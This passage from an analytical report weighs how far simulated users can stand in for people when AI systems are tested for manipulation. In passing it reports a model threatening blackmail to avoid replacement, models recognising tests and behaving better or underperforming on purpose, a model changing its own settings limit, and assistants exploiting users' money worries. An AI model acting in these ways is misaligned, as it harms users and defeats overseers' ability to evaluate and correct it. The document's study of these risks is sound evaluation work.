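independent ones. With the correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found between forecasting models, three are worth about 1.2. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar result by Kohli (2026), in which a panel of nine leading models used as judges carried about as much independent information as two.

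Disagreement between simulators is easier to interpret than agreement, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. The larger error must be at least half the gap between the answers. If one simulator puts a chatbot's effect at 5 points and another at 13, at least one is wrong by 4 points or more. Seshadri and colleagues' simulated customers differed by 8.9 points, so, apart from random variation between runs, at least one was off by about 4.5 points or more. A tester could find this out in an afternoon without recruiting anyone.

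Comparing two simulators gives only a lower bound on their error. If both give an effect of 13 points, the smallest possible error is zero, but the true effect could still be 5 points.

When two simulators give different results, a tester can look for the cause as Axtell and colleagues did, by making the simulators alike one feature at a time until their results agree. If replacing the model makes them agree, the two models play the user differently, and if only changing the prompt does, the result depended on the wording. This is harder than with Sugarscape because nobody can read the rule a language model follows when it changes a simulated user's opinion, but it may still show which part of the simulator to check against people.

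Disagreement between simulators can also help testers choose cases for a human trial. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Cases where the simulators disagree are an obvious choice for that set. The tester should also include a random sample of cases where they agree, because an error that all the simulators share would not show up as disagreement.

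Even a simulator that ranks systems correctly may not behave like a person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on tasks such as web apps and games. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the users. The researchers also sabotaged a simulator in ten ways and checked whether four existing evaluation methods detected the faults. The best method detected six, and none detected an instruction to favour one particular agent. The researchers' own method detected all ten, though they had designed it with such faults in mind. Favouritism is a real risk in a manipulation test if the simulated user and one of the systems under test come from the same company. Docking with a simulator from another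 company is an easy way to look for it, since a bias towards one company's chatbot should shrink or disappear when a different model plays the user.

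## What simulated evidence can support in a deployment decision

Some developers have set a level of manipulative capability above which they will release a model only with extra safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold that a model reaches if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and thereby cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

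Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first release. If the model hasn't reached the threshold, the company treats the risk as acceptable. If it has, the company adds safeguards and writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then reviews the safety case. The company also uses a lower alert threshold. It assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, any model it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the main threshold.

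The April 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons and loss of human control, but not manipulation. The airline assistant that talks a customer out of $270 would probably fall well below the manipulation threshold, and Google leaves lesser harms of this kind to its other policies.

### Where Google DeepMind used people and where it used simulated users

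Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such deployment decision. To measure Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to manipulate, the company had a chatbot play a user talking over a decision with it. In one condition, the company told Gemini only to help the user decide. In the other, it told Gemini to persuade the user to take a particular position and gave it a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The company also looked for tactics in the logs of its study with people.

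That study measured efficacy in 610 participants in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a model with the persuasive instructions and 189 read flashcards. The study compared how much the two groups changed their ratings and how willing they were to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

The two kinds of evidence supported different conclusions. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help. But it was not significantly better at changing people's minds. The company based its decision mainly on the human study and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

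That is reasonable for a threshold defined by effects on people. But the human study was too small to rule out a modest increase. At most 421 people talked to each model. If about half of them changed their minds, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the models would extend at least 6.8 percentage points either way. The rise in tactics led only to further monitoring and research.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, compared with material not written by AI. This was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold, but the card does not give the threshold's value. In the company's larger trials of Gemini 3 Pro, one measure of belief change about finance reached 4.76, and outsiders can't tell whether that would exceed the threshold.

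An odds ratio is also awkward for judging harm, which depends on how many people change their minds. If the flashcards change 10 per cent of minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that the model changes about 29 per cent, an increase of 19 percentage points. If the flashcards change 40 per cent, the same ratio means that the model changes about 71 per cent, an increase of 31 points.

Developers do not test every model separately. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the company relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Flash because Flash is less capable. In August 2026, it released a group of speech models based on tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached no threshold (Google DeepMind, 2026).

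This makes sense for knowledge of weapons, which a less capable model is likely to lack. General capability is a poorer guide to persuasion. In the political trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, further training and better prompts affected persuasiveness more than model size did, so a smaller model with different training could be more persuasive than a larger one.

Google DeepMind now devotes more of its reporting to manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on the subject, roughly twice as many as on cyber attacks, and includes tests by independent groups.

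### Other developers and European rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. To test for it, OpenAI had people rate how convincing its models' arguments were. It also used a test called MakeMePay, in which a model playing a con artist tried to get money from a simulated target played by another model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

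Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for manipulation in its 2025 versions, but Anthropic looked for related behaviour in its alignment assessments, which test whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of its system cards covers systematic deception, hidden goals and opportunistic blackmail. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 read emails from a fictional company and learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Because this test measures the model's propensity, an invented victim was enough to show something worrying about the model.

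xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation beside those on weapons and cybersecurity, so xAI's treatment is closer to Google DeepMind's.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. It does not specify whether the tests must use real people rather than simulated ones.

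The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, together with weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, built a sample company framework around the same four risks. The Code calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and lists both simulations and studies with people as possible methods. It also calls for developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during a test.

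A developer can therefore use simulated users under the Code but would have to defend their external validity. It could support a claim about how often a model uses manipulative tactics by pointing to realistic openings and broad coverage, but a claim that people would not change their minds would need evidence from people.

### Why a failed test is stronger evidence than a clean one

If a simulated customer mentions a debt and the tested assistant uses it to push an expensive loan, the assistant has shown that it will do this, whether or not a real customer would have taken the loan. A critic could object that the customer's message was unrealistic or that the judge model misread the assistant's reply. The tester can answer both objections by having people read the transcript and sending the assistant a similar message from a real customer.

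When a test finds no manipulation, relying on that result requires assumptions that nobody can check by reading the transcripts. One is that the test covered the situations in which the system would have manipulated someone. Suppose a tester lists 50 things that users might disclose, such as a bereavement or a gambling problem, and 40 decisions they might ask about. There are 1,225 possible pairs of disclosures, and combining each pair with each decision gives 49,000 situations, slightly more than the number of conversations in ImpactBench. If the system manipulates users in only one of those situations, and does so one time in ten, a test with one conversation per situation has a 90% chance of missing it.

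Testers can find failures more efficiently by starting with the most worrying situations and varying any that produce a borderline reply. But this makes the failure rate harder to interpret, because the conversations no longer represent ordinary use.

Relying on a clean result also means assuming that the system didn't behave better because it recognised the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

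Models have since become better at working out their circumstances. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. In one, the model must write a long answer, but its settings allow only short ones, so it has to notice the limit and change it. Spotting a simulated customer is a different task, but it also involves drawing conclusions from small clues. Gemini 3.1 Pro did less well on other challenges and stayed below the alert threshold for this ability too. Google DeepMind's Argon report has a subsection on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where a model that hid its abilities would be especially dangerous.

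Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and some evidence suggests that it can. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with being tested, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

Simulated users may make a test especially easy to recognise. The real customers in Zhou and colleagues' study often wrote in fragments, and a system that has processed millions of real messages could detect a customer who always writes in full, polite sentences.

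Testers can look for this problem by giving the system two sets of openings on the same subjects, one from real users who have consented and one from the simulator. If the system manipulates more often after the real openings, the simulated ones probably reveal that this is a test or lack something that prompts manipulation. Equal rates suggest that the simulated openings don't have these flaws, but the simulator's later turns still might.

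Recognizing that a user is simulated can also make a system look worse, because it may treat the conversation as a game and use tactics it would avoid with a real person. A failure is therefore most convincing if it also occurs with ordinary messages and nothing in the transcript suggests that the system thought the user was simulated.

### How much a pass lowers the risk

Suppose 10 per cent of systems are harmful, meaning they would leave an unacceptable number of real users worse off. A simulated test flags 60 per cent of the harmful systems and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. The table shows the results for 1,000 systems.

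| Test result | Harmful systems | Harmless systems | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Passed | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

If h is the share of systems that are harmful, c is the share of harmful systems the test catches and f is the share of harmless systems it flags, then

P(harmful, given a pass) = h(1 − c) / [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

A pass roughly halves the risk, from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent. If the test caught 95 per cent of harmful systems, only 5 harmful systems would pass along with the 720 harmless ones, and the risk after a pass would be 0.7 per cent.

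A flag raises the risk to 25 per cent, so three in four flagged systems are harmless. A manipulative transcript is still direct evidence of manipulative behaviour. Many of the 180 harmless systems may really have used manipulative tactics on simulated users that would not have worked on real people or harmed them much. A flag is a good reason to read the transcripts and run a trial with people, and a developer might fix the behaviour anyway because it disrespects users.

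Whether 5.3 per cent is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a harmful system is ten times as bad as holding back a harmless one, releasing a system is the better choice when the risk that it is harmful is below 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent. The developer should then hold back an untested system, which has a 10 per cent risk, but can release one that passes the weaker test. If releasing a harmful system is 30 times as bad, as it might be for a companion app for teenagers, the limit is 1 in 31, or 3.2 per cent, and the developer can release only a system that passes the stronger test.

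A better test can lose most of its advantage if AI systems recognise that they are being tested. Suppose the stronger test would catch 95 per cent of harmful systems, but a third of those recognise it and behave well. The catch rate then falls to 63 per cent, and the risk that a system that passes is harmful rises from 0.7 to 4.8 per cent.

Passing a second simulated test as good as the weaker one would lower the risk from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent.

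### Learning how many harmful systems a test catches

The 60 and 20 per cent figures are invented, and a developer can't learn the real ones from simulations alone. To find the catch rate, somebody has to identify harmful systems in trials with people and then see what share of those systems the simulated test flags.

Precisely estimating a test's catch rate, the share of harmful systems it flags, takes many systems known to be harmful. If studies with people show that 20 systems are harmful and the test flags 12 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a test catches at least 95 per cent of harmful systems, it would have to flag all of 59 known harmful ones. A new generation of models could also be harmful in ways the earlier ones were not.

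A simulated test can also look perfect if developers save money by running human trials only on the systems it flags. In the example, those trials would find the 60 harmful systems among the 240 flagged but none of the 40 that passed, so the test would appear to have caught every harmful system. To estimate how many it missed, the developer also has to run trials on a random sample of the systems that passed. Testing one in ten of the 760 passes would turn up about four harmful systems, which would suggest about 40 among all the passes.

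Developers could make harmful systems for this purpose by instructing ordinary models to manipulate, as Google DeepMind did in its trials. A single developer could produce dozens of versions with different prompts and goals, then test each on both people and simulated users. Obvious manipulators are easier to catch than subtle ones, so a better collection would include systems like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which treated most users well and encouraged the destructive habits of a few. Testing such a system on the people it targets would be unethical, so the catch rate for some of the most harmful systems may remain unknown.

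The human trials are imperfect too. They are short, have low stakes and often exclude vulnerable people, so some harmful systems will pass them. A simulated test whose results match those of the human trials could be missing the same harms.

### What regulators accept for medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have long had to decide when to trust a simulated patient. Under 2023 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the model to answer it. It then assesses how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The more the decision depends on the model and the worse the consequences, the more evidence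 the manufacturer has to provide that the model is credible.

The same reasoning would apply to manipulation tests. Simulation has little influence when a team uses simulated users to choose which five prompts to try on people, because the human trial will expose a bad choice. It has a lot of influence when a shop relies on it alone to choose between two versions of an assistant, but a mistake may cost customers only a few dollars. If a developer released a companion app for teenagers on simulated evidence alone, both the influence and the possible harm would be high, and the developer would need far better evidence that the simulator can be trusted.

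The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes machine learning, so it would not cover a customer played by a language model. In January 2025, however, the FDA published draft guidance that applies similar reasoning to AI models used in decisions about drugs.

The best-known success is a simulator of type 1 diabetes developed at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova. In 2008 the FDA accepted it in place of animal trials for testing some insulin treatments, including algorithms that adjust an insulin pump automatically. Its 300 virtual patients are split equally among adults, adolescents and children. An engineer can run an algorithm on all of them through days of meals and sleep, and check whether any patient's blood glucose becomes dangerously high or low.

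This was possible partly because researchers understood the mechanism. The simulator's equations describe how glucose enters the blood from a meal, how the body absorbs insulin and how insulin lowers glucose. Researchers had measured these flows in about 200 people by giving them meals with chemically labelled glucose. They could also check the outcome with a blood test, whose result is much harder to misreport than a belief.

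The simulator also replaced only animal tests, which are themselves an imperfect guide to how an algorithm will work for a young child after a meal. Trials with closely monitored people still followed, and they would probably have revealed an error in the simulator before the treatment reached the public.

Simulated users lack most of the advantages of the virtual patients used to test insulin pumps. Nobody has established equations for how an argument or a compliment changes a belief, and belief networks such as Moore and colleagues' are early attempts to write some. An insulin pump can't change a virtual patient's age or past by delivering insulin, but a chatbot's messages can change which person a language model is playing. A chatbot might also recognise the simulation and behave better, which a pump can't do. The 300 virtual patients stay the same until their developers publish a new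 version, while a company can update or withdraw the language model behind a simulated user at any time. Either change makes past validation less useful.

A developer could more easily add the missing stage between simulation and public release. It could treat tests on simulated users like animal trials of a drug, and always follow them with a monitored study of people. Passing the simulated test would then allow the developer to start that study, but not to release the system.

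### How far developers should rely on simulation

The argument for relying more on simulation is strongest where the alternative is no test, because a test that catches 60 per cent of harmful systems is then a big improvement. Thousands of businesses build assistants on other companies' models and add their own instructions, and in the airline example an instruction was enough to make a model exploit a customer's money worries. Few of these businesses will recruit 600 people whenever they edit a prompt, but they could run a few thousand simulated conversations overnight.

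Detecting rare behaviour also requires many conversations. Ruling out a rate above about 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 conversations with no manipulative attempts. At 14 minutes per conversation, testing with people would take 700 hours for every version of the system. Developers make many versions, and Google DeepMind, for example, tested several of Gemini 3 Pro before its release.

Simulation is also the only ethical way to see how a system treats someone in a crisis before real people in crisis use it. A tester can pose as a gambler who has just lost the rent money and see how the assistant replies. If it encourages another bet, that reply is unacceptable even if the tester's portrayal was unrealistic.

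Cost is a weak reason for developers of frontier models to avoid trials with people. At £10 an hour for half an hour each, 610 participants would earn about £3,000 in total. Designing the study, getting ethical approval and analysing the results cost more, but the total is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Google DeepMind has shown that a company can run a human trial for a major release.

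Developers also have an interest in the result. A company that chooses the simulator, the personas and the pass mark can make its system look safe without reporting anything false. If it also trains the system on the simulator it later uses for testing, the system may learn to avoid only the behaviour that this simulator brings out. Independent testers would reduce both problems if they used their own simulators, with prompts the developer had not seen.

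A reassuring simulated result might also lead a developer to skip a human trial it would otherwise have run. This risk is serious because simulators seem to be least accurate for emotional pressure and for minorities of users, where much of the harm is likely to be. A developer could avoid this risk by deciding in advance which products need a human trial whatever the simulation shows.

These arguments suggest that businesses that now do no simulated testing should do a lot of it, and that developers of frontier models should not run fewer human trials.

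### Evidence for each claim

The table matches the claims a developer might make with the evidence each would need, and with the decisions that evidence could justify.

| Claim | Simulated evidence | Evidence from people | Decision it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the system sometimes attempts manipulation | Transcripts of manipulative replies to plausible messages | Human readers confirm a sample of the judge's verdicts | Fix the behaviour, or delay the release |
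| Comparison: system A attempts it more often than system B | The same openings for both, a realistic mix of users, and a ranking that holds with different kinds of simulator | A smaller set of real conversations to check the ranking | Choose one version over another |
| Effect size: a conversation moves beliefs by a stated amount | Optional, and useful mainly to make a human estimate slightly more precise | A randomised trial of this system in a similar setting | Compare the system with a threshold such as Google DeepMind's |
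| Safety: the system is safe to deploy | Wide coverage, including rare and vulnerable users, checks for test recognition, and a known catch rate | Trials, follow-ups over months and monitoring after release | Release, if the remaining risk is acceptable |

For the safety claim, a gradual release can supply evidence that neither a simulation nor a short trial provides. Suppose a service expects a million conversations a day and first opens to 1 per cent of its users. If the system manipulates the user in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, it would do so in 30 of the first day's 10,000. A judge model that catches all 30 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag about 130 transcripts, which a small team could read in a day. The developer could then withdraw the system before it reached the other 99 per cent of users, though it would already have manipulated 30 real people.
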